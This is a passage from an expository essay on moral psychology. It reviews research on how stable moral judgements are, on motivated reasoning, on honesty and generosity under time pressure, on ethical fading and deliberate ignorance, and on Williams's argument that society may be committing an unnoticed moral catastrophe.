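People also change their answers when nobody has asked them to think again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names. Participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it".

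The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, the same figure an earlier team had found. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the middle of the scale, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals covered an average of 3.6 points, which is more than a small shift around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements. Footbridge was steadier than most, with 10% of ratings reversing.

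People who changed their minds after a week may have done so because they kept thinking about the dilemmas or talked them over with a friend. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session. Someone who has found a good reason to change their view should stick with the new one, but most of the changes did not last. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again by the third.

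Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Only 16% said this had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. The people who changed their answers were not especially open-minded, according to a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing evidence.

Some of the instability must come from the measurement. People filling in an online survey may click carelessly or take the question less seriously than a real emergency. But the correlation was similar to those for other moral judgement questionnaires, so answers to sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable.

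A moral judgement can survive several minutes of careful thought and still change days later for no particular reason, which complicates the idea that moral intuitions resist deliberation. People who reverse themselves in this way fail the consistency test even though the wording and order of the cases stayed the same. Experimenters who ask people to deliberate between two sessions need a comparison group who don't, or they will mistake ordinary drift for the effects of thinking.

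### Thinking about reasons

How people use their thinking time may matter more than how much they have. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. It did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their general preference for acting or doing nothing.

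This result is not very surprising, although Greene's original theory would suggest that reflection strengthens the influence of consequences instead. A person who looks for a reason not to push the man will soon think of the rule against killing, and few people ever give a much better reason than a rule. Thomson's long argument about the bystander's rights is a more elaborate example of the same thing.

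Haidt could explain the result differently. If people consult their intuition and then look for a respectable way to defend it, familiar rules are the easiest defence to find, and once people have found one, they may feel bound to follow it in the next dilemma. On this view, thinking about reasons still changes the judgement, which gives private reasoning more influence than Haidt usually allows. We can't tell from the experiment whether greater sensitivity to norms is an improvement, because that depends on whether the norms are sound and apply to trolley dilemmas.

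The finding may also help explain why giving people more time has so little effect on average. One person may use the extra minute to think about the five lives, another to think about the rule against killing, and a third to reread the story. A researcher who sets only the length of the pause doesn't control how people use it.

### Do reflective people answer differently?

Another approach is to compare people who like to reflect with those who do not, without making anyone think longer. Researchers often measure this tendency with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two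 together $1.20.

People who do well on such tests tend to give more utilitarian responses. Simpson (2024) describes considerable evidence for this link when the person who dies is someone else (*Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*). Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) support the link with several measures (*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*).

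Greene's supporters could argue that such comparisons are a better test than the experiments, since a lifelong habit of checking one's first answer probably has much more influence than a single instruction from a psychologist. But reflective people may also have more education, or more practice at accepting the premises of artificial puzzles, and either could explain the correlation. A participant who accepts that a large man's body will certainly stop a trolley has one less reason to object to pushing him.

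Reflective people may also be more lenient. If they are slower to condemn anything, including the sex between the siblings Julie and Mark, they will more often say that it is acceptable to push the man. Researchers will record this as a utilitarian response, though saving five lives may have had little influence on the answer. The congruent dilemmas used in process dissociation can help distinguish leniency from concern for consequences, because a lenient person will be more tolerant of the harm in those dilemmas too. Researchers should also ask about wrongs that don't involve sacrificing anyone.

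Even if further work rules out leniency and reflective people really do care more about consequences, De Neys calls it a fallacy to conclude that the utilitarian response is correct in the way that 5 cents is the correct price of the ball. Psychologists first studied intuition and deliberation with logic and probability puzzles chosen because the obvious answer is wrong, and people who deliberate do better on such puzzles. Some readers then took this to be true of deliberation in general, although the researchers who developed the theory had warned against it.

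Deliberation can even make people worse at arithmetic. In an experiment by Beilock and DeCaro, people had to say whether problems such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. They could calculate the answer step by step, or notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. This shortcut can fail, since 10 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. But on tests where it gave the right answer, people with less mental capacity outperformed people with more, who tended to do the full calculation and sometimes made mistakes. We can check answers in arithmetic, but Footbridge has no agreed answer, so knowing that someone deliberated helps us even less in judging whether their verdict is correct.

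### Is the utilitarian response slower?

Baron and Gürçay concluded from a meta-analysis of 26 experiments that response time does not reliably predict which answer a person gives to a moral dilemma. If utilitarian responses came from correcting an intuition, they should take longer. People are slow to approve of the push in Footbridge, but approving is also the less common answer there, and people generally take longer to give uncommon answers. Tinghög and colleagues explain that research by Baron and others found no difference in speed for dilemmas where people were equally likely to give either answer.

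*An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* recorded how people moved a computer mouse as they chose between two answers, to see whether deliberation corrects an initial emotional response. The paths did not support this sequence of emotion first and deliberation second. Someone who felt an immediate "no" and then overruled it might be expected to start towards "no" and then swerve towards "yes".

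In 2023, Greene wrote that De Neys had made a compelling case, and accepted that neither response is reliably faster than the other. Greene said he had long thought of his two processes as fast and slow. He now agrees that both responses come to mind quickly and that people need further thought to decide between them.

Greene has not accepted that deontological and utilitarian responses are the same kind of response. De Neys describes a conflict between two intuitions, and Greene replies that this leaves out where they come from. His main evidence is that damage to different parts of the brain shifts people's answers in opposite directions. He also thinks the deontological response is more intuitive in one important sense, because it depends on a feeling that the act is wrong. That feeling is stronger when the act involves pushing someone than when it involves a switch, and he says this difference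 affects people unconsciously and is hard to defend. (In the paired stories of Cushman, Young and Hauser, people could often cite physical contact as their reason, so the influence is not always unconscious.) The utilitarian response depends on an explicit understanding of costs and benefits, even if comparing five lives with one takes hardly any time.

The revised theory fits the experiments on time and load much better than the original did, but it is harder to test with them. If people have both answers available from the start and must deliberate to choose between them, Greene no longer has a clear reason to predict which answer they will choose when they have longer to think.

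## Reasoning when one's own interests are at stake

Most people in the trolley experiments had nothing to gain from their answers. Suppose instead that you want to move out of a flat you share. You have found a better room, but you would have to take it in two weeks and leave your flatmate to pay the whole rent. You want this to be all right, so you look up your agreement with her, find that it requires two weeks' notice, and decide that you are doing nothing wrong. If it had required two months, you might have kept looking for a justification, such as how often she left you the washing-up.

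Motivated reasoning can make someone's conduct worse. A person wants an outcome, searches for a principle that permits it, and stops searching once they have found one. Suppose someone wants to leave and justifies leaving by an agreement they made. Keeping to an agreement is a good principle, and nothing they told themselves was false, but they would have kept searching if the first principle they found had told them to stay.

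Extra thinking time can be a disadvantage in a search like this. Suppose, for illustration, that each consideration that comes to mind independently has a one-in-three chance of favouring the move. A person who decides to move at the first favourable consideration has a 33% chance of finding one on the first try, 70% within three tries and 87% within five. A person who weighs all five and follows the majority will decide to move only 21% of the time. More time to deliberate therefore makes the first person more likely to move and the second less likely.

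### Excusing one's own unfair choice

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) tested whether it takes effort to excuse oneself. They had 94 people assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger (Begley, *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*). The hard task was a set of maths and logic problems. The easy one was a brief survey and a picture game that together took 10 minutes (Jones, 2011). The researchers compared how fair people rated taking the easy task themselves with how fair they rated it when someone else did. Some people made these ratings under cognitive load.

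Without cognitive load, people judged their own choice more leniently than the same choice by another person, but under load this difference disappeared. The researchers' interpretation, as summarised by their university (Northeastern University, 2008), is that people are just as sensitive to their own wrongdoing as to anyone else's, and that the leniency comes from rationalising it. Load did not change people's verdicts on Julie and Mark, so condemning the siblings seems to need little deliberation, and apparently less than excusing oneself does.

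The experiment shows this only for what people said about a choice they had already made. Load did not make anyone give the stranger the easy task. Distracted people may also rate things less carefully, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The sample was also small, with 94 people divided among four conditions.

*Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* followed up an earlier study by the same pair with more than 1,200 people in the United States. But that earlier study examined whether people forgive members of their own group more readily than outsiders, so the replication cannot confirm the result about cognitive load. Du and colleagues disputed the general idea in 2019, arguing that people who rely on intuition apply their standards more flexibly, which would make them more hypocritical rather than less.

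In *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote that he suspected moral reflection sometimes helps people behave well and sometimes only strengthens their rationalisations. He did not know which happens more often.

### Picking the principle that fits

People can also cheat a little by choosing which standard to apply, even if they keep the same standards for everyone. In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues asked 88 students about throwing a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people belonged to the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 people belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to imagine Tyrone as Black and Chip as White.

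The students rated the sacrifice and general statements, for example that it is sometimes necessary to let a few innocent people die for a greater good. Liberal students agreed more with sacrificing people for a greater good when the victim was named Chip than when he was named Tyrone. Students who were more conservative showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 176 people who judged whether to throw an injured man, again named Chip or Tyrone, off an overloaded lifeboat.

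Conservatives showed a similar pattern in response to a different story. Another 144 students read about a military attack in Iraq whose planners foresaw civilian deaths but did not intend them. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths for the greater good when American troops killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians. Liberals' answers did not reliably differ between the two versions.

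Few people thought such differences were justified. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87% said a victim's race should not matter in these decisions, and 87% said the same of nationality. When the researchers asked some readers of the lifeboat story whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92% said no.

A further experiment gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. Their two answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to oppose both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more favourable to both. The students clearly felt bound by the principle they had just endorsed. But whom they read about first had influenced their choice of principle, so a biased first answer could lead to a consistent second one.

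These results need repeating with larger samples, since most of the important differences had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. The last experiment is the weakest. Students who had unscrambled sentences containing patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths than students whose sentences were about multiculturalism, but researchers have had trouble repeating other findings obtained by this method. The motive in all five studies was also political, and no participant stood to gain anything from sacrificing Chip.

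*Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* describes an experiment in which people had money at stake and fairness conflicted with telling the truth. People tended to follow whichever principle served their own interests. For example, someone might tell the truth when it brings them most of the money, but lie to make the split equal when the truth would leave them with less. Each choice can be defended on moral grounds, so an observer who sees only one of them has no reason to suspect self-interest.

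### Are people honest before they have time to think?

If people use deliberation to find excuses, they should behave better when they have no time to deliberate, provided their first impulse is good. Someone whose first impulse is to take the money may need time to resist it.

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had students roll a die under a paper cup and look through a small hole in the top, so that nobody else could see the result. Students could earn more by reporting a higher number, from 10 shekels (about $2.50) for a one to 60 for a six, though the researchers paid only some of them, chosen at random. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a much higher average means that some students lied.

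In one experiment, 72 students rolled a die three times and had to report the first roll. Shalvi and a different group of colleagues had already found that people lie more in this situation, apparently because reporting a six from the second roll feels less dishonest than inventing one. Students with a 20-second limit reported an average of 4.56, compared with 3.87 for students with no limit. In the other experiment, 72 students rolled only once, so they had no later roll to report instead. The average report was 4.38 with an eight-second limit and 3.42 without one.

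Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people automatically tend to serve themselves, and that to be honest they need both time and no excuse for lying. Motivated reasoning may still play a part, because students who had seen three die rolls lied even when they had plenty of time.

Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated the single-roll experiment with two larger samples, of 428 and 297 people, and time pressure did not increase cheating in either. The results from the sample of 428 were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it increased cheating. FORRT's *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment.

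Researchers also tempt people to cheat in other ways, such as letting them mark their own tests. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined the results of 73 experiments on a total of 12,711 people. Each experiment compared people in ordinary conditions with people whom the experimenters had pushed towards intuition, for instance by hurrying, distracting or tiring them.

The results seemed to depend on who would lose from the lie. In the 57 studies where the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 40% of people would lie in ordinary conditions, about 49% would lie when relying on intuition. In the 16 studies where the victim was another person, such as a fellow participant, intuition made almost no difference on average. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people immediately feel both a temptation to lie and a reluctance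 to hurt someone, and that the two cancel out.

This is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. The difference between the two kinds of victim had a p-value of 0.052. Effects in the studies with an abstract victim ranged from intuition cutting the odds of lying by more than half to multiplying them by five. Thirty of the 73 experiments relied on depletion, a disputed method. A companion analysis of how much people lied found that statistically significant results had about five times the odds of being published, so some of the effect may come from missing studies.

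The results were clearer in the seven most precise experiments, where intuition raised the odds of lying by 57% when the victim was abstract and lowered them by a third when the victim was a person. But all four experiments with a personal victim came from Valerio Capraro or his group. In two of them, people reported which of two groups they were in. If they told the truth, they and another participant earned 10 cents each. If they lied, they earned 15 cents and the other participant earned five. In one experiment, 33% of people with five seconds to answer lied, compared with 39% of those who had longer. In the other, the figures were 31% and 38%.

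Hurried people may be honest here partly because they haven't noticed that they could lie. Reporting the number you have just seen takes no thought, but lying for profit requires working out what another answer would pay. This could also explain why only 23% of hurried people lied, compared with 35% of those with more time, in an experiment by Lohse and colleagues that Köbis and colleagues include, even though the lie hurt nobody in particular. Similarly, *Limited capacity to lie* reports that people under cognitive load were more honest about their die rolls. People who don't notice that they could lie haven't resisted temptation, so their honesty is weak evidence about their motives.

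Speed doesn't reliably bring out the truth in other settings either. Pinker's *Time Pressure Can Squeeze the Truth* describes research by John Protzko in which people answering questions about themselves were more likely to give the flattering answer when rushed. Protzko's team and three independent laboratories have replicated the result. Many people are well practiced at making themselves sound good, and may be able to do it without stopping to think.

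### Are people generous before they have time to think?

Research on generosity has followed a similar course. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak put people into anonymous groups of four and asked each person how much money to contribute to a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally, so each dollar contributed returned 50 cents to every member of the group, including the giver. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but each person earns most by contributing nothing. People who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait 10 seconds before deciding, which suggested that people's first impulse is to be generous and that reflection makes them greedier.

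In 2017, 21 research teams repeated one of these experiments. Across all participants, the hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the group that waited, essentially no difference. But about two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones contributed about 10 percentage points more.

This second comparison isn't a fair test, although it appears to support Rand. Suppose generous people decide quickly whatever the instructions, while people tempted to keep their money take longer. Leaving out everyone who missed the deadline would then remove mostly selfish people from the hurried group and hardly anyone from the other. The hurried group would look more generous even if the deadline changed nobody's mind.

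Meta-analyses differ on whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis supported the idea. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 people and found a weaker effect, with no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Such instructions reveal what result the experimenter hopes for. Tinghög and colleagues also found no clear effect of time pressure or cognitive load on how much people gave away.

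Here too, an average change near zero could hide changes in both directions. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, checked this in seven studies with the two-response design. People playing economic games chose between a selfish option and one that benefited others, first under pressure and then at leisure.

Most people kept their first choice, both among those who ended up choosing the generous option and among those who ended up choosing the selfish one. Bago and colleagues conclude that both choices usually come from intuition, and that people's intuitions differ. As in the trolley version of the design, some participants may have repeated their first answer just to look consistent. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that people in general are selfish or generous by default.

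It also suggests a limit on motivated reasoning. If people regularly reasoned their way out of good impulses, many who began with the generous answer would have switched to the selfish one. But the games are simple and give players few excuses for keeping the money. They can hardly claim, for example, that an agreement entitled them to it.

### Three minutes to think

Two groups of researchers asked directly whether people should stop and think before a tempting choice, and they got opposite answers.

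Brian Gunia and his colleagues gave people a chance to earn more by lying to another participant. According to a summary from the Kellogg School of Management (Trang, 2011), some had to choose at once, some spent three minutes thinking first, and others exchanged an email with a stranger who faced the same choice and planned to be either honest or self-interested. Trang reports that 84% of one set of people told the truth and 53% of another, but these figures combine people who decided alone with those who exchanged emails.

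Chen-Bo Zhong (2011) warned of the "ethical dangers" of deliberation. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, he described asking some people about their feelings, such as what they felt when they thought about George W. Bush, and having others do calculations. Everyone then played a game in which they could lie. Köbis and colleagues report the number of liars in each of Zhong's experiments.

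| Experiment | Liars without deliberation | Liars after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Gunia and colleagues | 15 of 34 who chose at once (44%) | 4 of 30 who thought for three minutes (13%) |
| Zhong, first experiment | 8 of 22 in the intuitive group (36%) | 15 of 22 in the deliberative group (68%) |
| Zhong, second experiment | 6 of 20 in the intuitive group (30%) | 13 of 21 in the deliberative group (62%) |

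(In their introduction, Köbis and colleagues cite Zhong's paper as evidence that intuition makes people dishonest, but the counts go the other way.)

With so few people in each group, either result could be due to chance or greatly exaggerated. If both are roughly right, the most likely explanation is that the participants were thinking about different things. Gunia's participants had three minutes to consider whether to lie to somebody. The calculations in Zhong's study did not have to concern the decision, and he says they increased lying even when they had nothing to do with economics. He thinks calculating makes people disregard feelings, such as guilt, that would otherwise deter them. His example is a finance chief who feels bad about misreporting earnings but has learned to ignore his feelings, and so can easily think of reasons to do it.

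Gunia's participants who told the truth described the choice as a moral matter, while those who lied described it as a matter of self-interest. This fits the idea that what they thought about affected what they did. But someone who has already decided to lie has a good reason to describe the decision as merely financial, so the choice could have shaped the description.

*Compensatory Ethics*, by Zhong, Ku and colleagues, complicates the comparison because people with more time to deliberate made less ethical decisions. Keith Murnighan worked on both this study and Gunia's. The team noticed afterwards that people seemed to be balancing their choices, behaving worse after a good decision and better after a bad one. A person with time to think may remember a recent good deed and use it to excuse a lapse.

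### Thinking about fairness or about profit

If the effect depends on what people think about, an experimenter should be able to change it by telling them what to consider. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, using decisions about whether to punish somebody for taking advantage.

Participants played 20 rounds, each with a different partner. Both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, that player gained 20 cents and the other lost 10. The participant could then pay a few cents to punish the partner, who lost 10 cents for every cent paid. Punishing brought no profit, since the two would not meet again. The researchers focused mainly on what they call moral punishment, in which a cooperator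 punishes a partner who defected. They used a statistical model to separate this from a general tendency to punish everyone.

In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit made moral punishment less likely. In the second, with 508 people, having to think for 30 seconds made moral punishment more likely than deciding straight away. Both results suggest that people need some deliberation before they will pay to enforce a rule.

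But in the second experiment, having to pause and think made people stricter with others without making them fairer. People who had to think were more likely to punish a partner for defecting when they had just defected themselves. They also cooperated less often, even though they had no extra time for that choice.

In the third experiment, all 527 participants had 30 seconds to think, but what they had to consider varied. Some thought about whether punishing would be profitable and how it would affect their own balance. Others thought about how fair their partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment. Those who thought about fairness were more likely to use moral punishment. They also cooperated more and were less likely to punish partners who had cooperated when they themselves had not.

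This is the best evidence that the content of deliberation matters, because both groups had the same amount of time to think. But the effects were small, and no group deliberated without guidance, so we can't tell whether considering fairness improved people's behaviour or considering profit made it worse. Participants could also have guessed from the instructions what the experimenters expected. Their partners were computer programs, although they did not learn this until the end. As Philippsen and colleagues acknowledge, some people probably punished simply because they were annoyed at losing 10 cents.

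A similar pattern appears in decisions that have little to do with morality. *A devil on each shoulder* reports that cognitive load weakened self-control in smokers who had recently smoked but strengthened it in those craving a cigarette. In a second study, hungry dieters chose less healthy snacks when they had time to deliberate than when they had to choose immediately. People who badly want something may use time to deliberate to justify having it.

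Discussing a choice with others can change what someone considers. In *Risk-taking for others* (2022), people chose between two gambles, one of which was better for them but riskier for someone else. They chose the gamble that was safer for the other person more often after discussing the consequences with a group than after thinking alone. Someone thinking alone can avoid dwelling on the other person, and may even prefer not to know how the choice will harm that person, but avoiding the subject is harder when someone else in the group raises it.

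*Don't Just Trust Your Gut* (Arkan, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) responds to studies that link deliberation with worse behaviour by defending a more specific kind of deliberation, in which people think about the norms that apply to their decision. The punishment experiments give this some support. But thinking about a norm isn't enough to guard against motivated reasoning. You were thinking about a norm when you looked up the notice period in your agreement, and so were Uhlmann's students when they decided whether Chip or Tyrone should die. You would also have to consider the norms that count against what you want, such as not leaving somebody with a bill she can't pay.

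## Wrongs that people do not notice

Someone who looks up the notice period in an agreement has at least noticed that leaving might be unfair. Suppose instead that you fill in the letting agent's form, book a van and think only about whether you will get your deposit back. It doesn't occur to you that your flatmate will have to pay the whole rent. You aren't making excuses, because you don't think you have anything to excuse. Another week to think wouldn't help, because you would spend it on the practical details of the move.

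Sacrificial dilemmas can't test whether people notice a wrong, because the experimenter describes the victims and asks outright whether the act is wrong. In ordinary life, people usually have to notice the moral question themselves, among everything else a decision involves.

### When a moral decision looks like a business one

In ethical fading, a person stops noticing the moral side of a decision while attending to something else, such as cost. In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Tenbrunsel and Messick treat this as a kind of self-deception and list four things that encourage it. One is euphemism, since a manager may find it easier to "release" forty people than to sack them. Another is a series of small steps, none of which seems to matter much. The others are mistakes about what caused a harm and the difficulty of seeing a situation from anyone else's position. The result is bounded ethicality,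 a term from Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji's *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (2005).

Even a fine meant to improve behaviour may have this effect. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked people whether they would cooperate when cheating was profitable. In one scenario, an industry that emitted toxic gases had agreed to limit them. People who faced a weak penalty for cheating cooperated less than people who faced none. The penalty also made them more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, which is how Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, quoted in Cooley's *Ethical Fading*, explain the result.

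Ethics Unwrapped's *Framing* gives a similar example from a day care centre that began to fine parents for arriving late. Late pick-ups increased, apparently because parents now felt they were buying the staff's time. But a small fine might also lead a father who had imagined that the staff were furious to conclude that they minded only a little. He would then have considered whether it was wrong to be late and decided, perhaps correctly, that it wasn't very wrong. The same could be true of a weak penalty for pollution.

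According to The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), Tenbrunsel has also reported that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as an ethical decision behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as a business decision. Neither these figures nor the liars' descriptions in Gunia's experiment show whether people classified the decision before or after they acted.

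To test cause and effect, researchers have to influence how people see the decision. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) did this in *It's Just Business* with 219 people online. One group watched a technology company's advertisement about productivity at work, a second watched one from the same company about helping children to communicate, a third watched a general advertisement, and a fourth watched none. Participants then imagined dividing $87, and could lie about the amount to the other person, who knew only that it was between $5 and $90.

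People who had seen the workplace advertisement misstated the sum by $15.25 on average, compared with $5.76 for those who had seen the one about children and $16.09 for those who had watched nothing. The advertisement about children therefore seems to have made people more honest, while the workplace one did not make them less honest. Perhaps most people don't think about honesty in a game like this until something reminds them of it. The evidence is modest, because the money was imaginary, the advertisement about helping children may simply have put people in a kinder mood, and a second study using different prompts found only a marginal difference.

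Time to think may sometimes reverse ethical fading, in which people stop noticing that a decision raises a moral question. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, describe an experiment by Kern and Chugh in which negotiators who stood to lose something were more likely to lie and seek inside information than those who stood to gain. The difference disappeared when the experimenters removed the time pressure. Most of the other studies in the review link bad behaviour to conditions such as high stakes, competition or anonymity. Rees and her co-authors suggest that fading could explain these links, but greed could also explain many of them, and few of the studies checked whether the wrongdoers had noticed the moral question.

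### Predicting and remembering one's own conduct

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel think that planning ahead and looking back often fail to catch such lapses. In their account, people predict their behaviour by thinking about how they should act, then act on what they want at the time, and later remember what they did as closer to their values than it was. A month before the better room came up, you might have said you would never leave a flatmate in difficulty. A year after moving out, you may remember only that you gave the required notice.

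The evidence is stronger for the predictions than for the memories. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity drive. About 83% said they would, but only 43% did. The same students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, so they predicted other people's behavior much more accurately than their own. Some who didn't buy may just have forgotten or walked another way that day, which is more a planning failure than a moral one. Still, people who are confident they will behave well have little reason to prepare for temptation.

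Stanley and De Brigard (2019) argue in a review that when people remember their wrongs, they compare recent ones with older ones and conclude that they have improved. Some of them will be right, but the comparison also lets a person remember an unkind act accurately without feeling any need to think about it again. Tenbrunsel told Notre Dame News that most people wrongly believe they are more ethical than the majority of their peers.

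Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe a "should self" that governs prediction and memory and a "want self" that governs action. This theory explains less than it seems to, because saying that the want self took over mostly amounts to saying that people did what they wanted. We can't tell from this whether they had stopped seeing the moral question or saw it and ignored it.

### Seeing bias in other people

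People who resolve to watch for their own moral blind spots may still miss them, because people tend to see bias in others and not in themselves. Emily Pronin calls this the bias blind spot. In 2002 she, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to Stanford students, who rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. In another study, people rated themselves on good and bad qualities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Most of those who had done so still said their own ratings were accurate or even too modest.

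Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their actions but themselves by their own thoughts and motives. Suppose a doctor accepts expensive dinners from a drug company and often prescribes its drugs. His patients may suspect that the dinners influence him. He examines his motives, finds only concern for his patients, and sincerely concludes that the dinners have no effect. If they influence him without his awareness, no amount of introspection would reveal it, and a careful search might make him more confident that he is unbiased.

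The studies show that too many people think they are less biased than average for all of them to be right. They can't show that any particular person is wrong, since some people are. People's belief that they are less biased makes it harder to correct a bias by telling them about it, because each of them may agree that the bias exists but think of a colleague rather than themselves.

### Choosing not to know

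Some people fail to notice a wrong because they have avoided looking. Rees and colleagues quote a trader who had wondered how Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund could produce such steady returns, which everyone knew to be statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said. Rees and colleagues call this ethical fading, but the trader must have had some idea of what he might find if he stopped himself from wondering.

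Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) studied this kind of deliberate ignorance with two versions of a game. One player chose between options A and B, and the choice determined how much money that player and an anonymous partner received.

| Choice | Player receives | Partner receives, version 1 | Partner receives, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

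When players knew they were in version 1, about three quarters of them chose B, giving up a dollar so that their partner would get four more. Another group knew their own payoffs but not which version they were playing, though they could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click it, and among everyone in this group who was playing version 1, fewer than 40% chose B. Evidently, many people who would have been generous if told the facts preferred to choose A and leave open the chance that it did no harm.

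Other researchers have repeated the game in many forms. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Of these people, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, which reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. If 60 people in 100 would be generous when told the consequences, about 44 would be generous when they could choose not to know.

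Vu and her co-authors think that people avoid the information partly to protect a good opinion of themselves. But Big Think notes that the analysis could not rule out inattention. A player who clicks quickly through an experiment for a few dollars may ignore the button without thinking about the partner. A reminder should help an inattentive player, but a player who is avoiding guilt may resist it. Vu warns that moral pressure can threaten people's self-image and so encourage them not to find out, although she says this needs more testing. If she is right, the lesson of the advertisement experiment is less clear, because the moral reminder there seemed to help people who had no chance to look away.

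Deliberate ignorance also limits what deliberation can do. In the game, a player who has avoided the information may still choose A however carefully he reasons, because nothing he knows counts against it.

### Wrongs that a whole society overlooks

A friend can point out a wrong that only one person has missed, but this is less likely when the friend, the newspapers and the law have missed it too. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably overlooking a moral catastrophe, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible, as slavery was. He assumes that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, and that a sincere mistake doesn't make an act right.

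Williams gives two arguments for his conclusion. The inductive argument is that nearly every earlier society has committed terrible wrongs, and many of the people responsible seem to have thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. We are also proud of our progress and can't see how much remains to be made. Williams adds that his parents grew up when many people took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, which would be remarkably lucky.

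Williams says that he is not a historian and that this is largely his own impression. Later societies may also have learned from earlier ones, which would make the Roman record a poor guide to ours. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have had parents who got nearly everything right, and that our parents did not.

The disjunctive argument rests on the number of ways a society can be wrong, not on history. A society can be wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, what it owes to the poor or to future people, how to punish, and much else. It can often be wrong in opposite directions. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States permits about a million killings a year. If they don't, perhaps a million women a year are taking on life-changing burdens after accidental pregnancies because their culture taught them they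 should. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, killing 100 million pigs a year is comparable to killing a million people.

Imagine someone who is 95% sure that society is not making a catastrophic mistake on each of 15 independent questions. By their estimate, the chance that society is avoiding catastrophe on all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%. They should think it more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is under way, even though each one is unlikely.

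The result depends a great deal on how confident you are in each answer and whether the possible errors are independent. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% on each question lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 54% to 14%. At 95% confidence, the chance would be only 5% if you were either wrong about everything or wrong about nothing, and 75% if at most one of the 15 fears could be true. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible errors exclude each other. This is reasonable, but nobody has a good way to decide whether 95% is the right starting figure.

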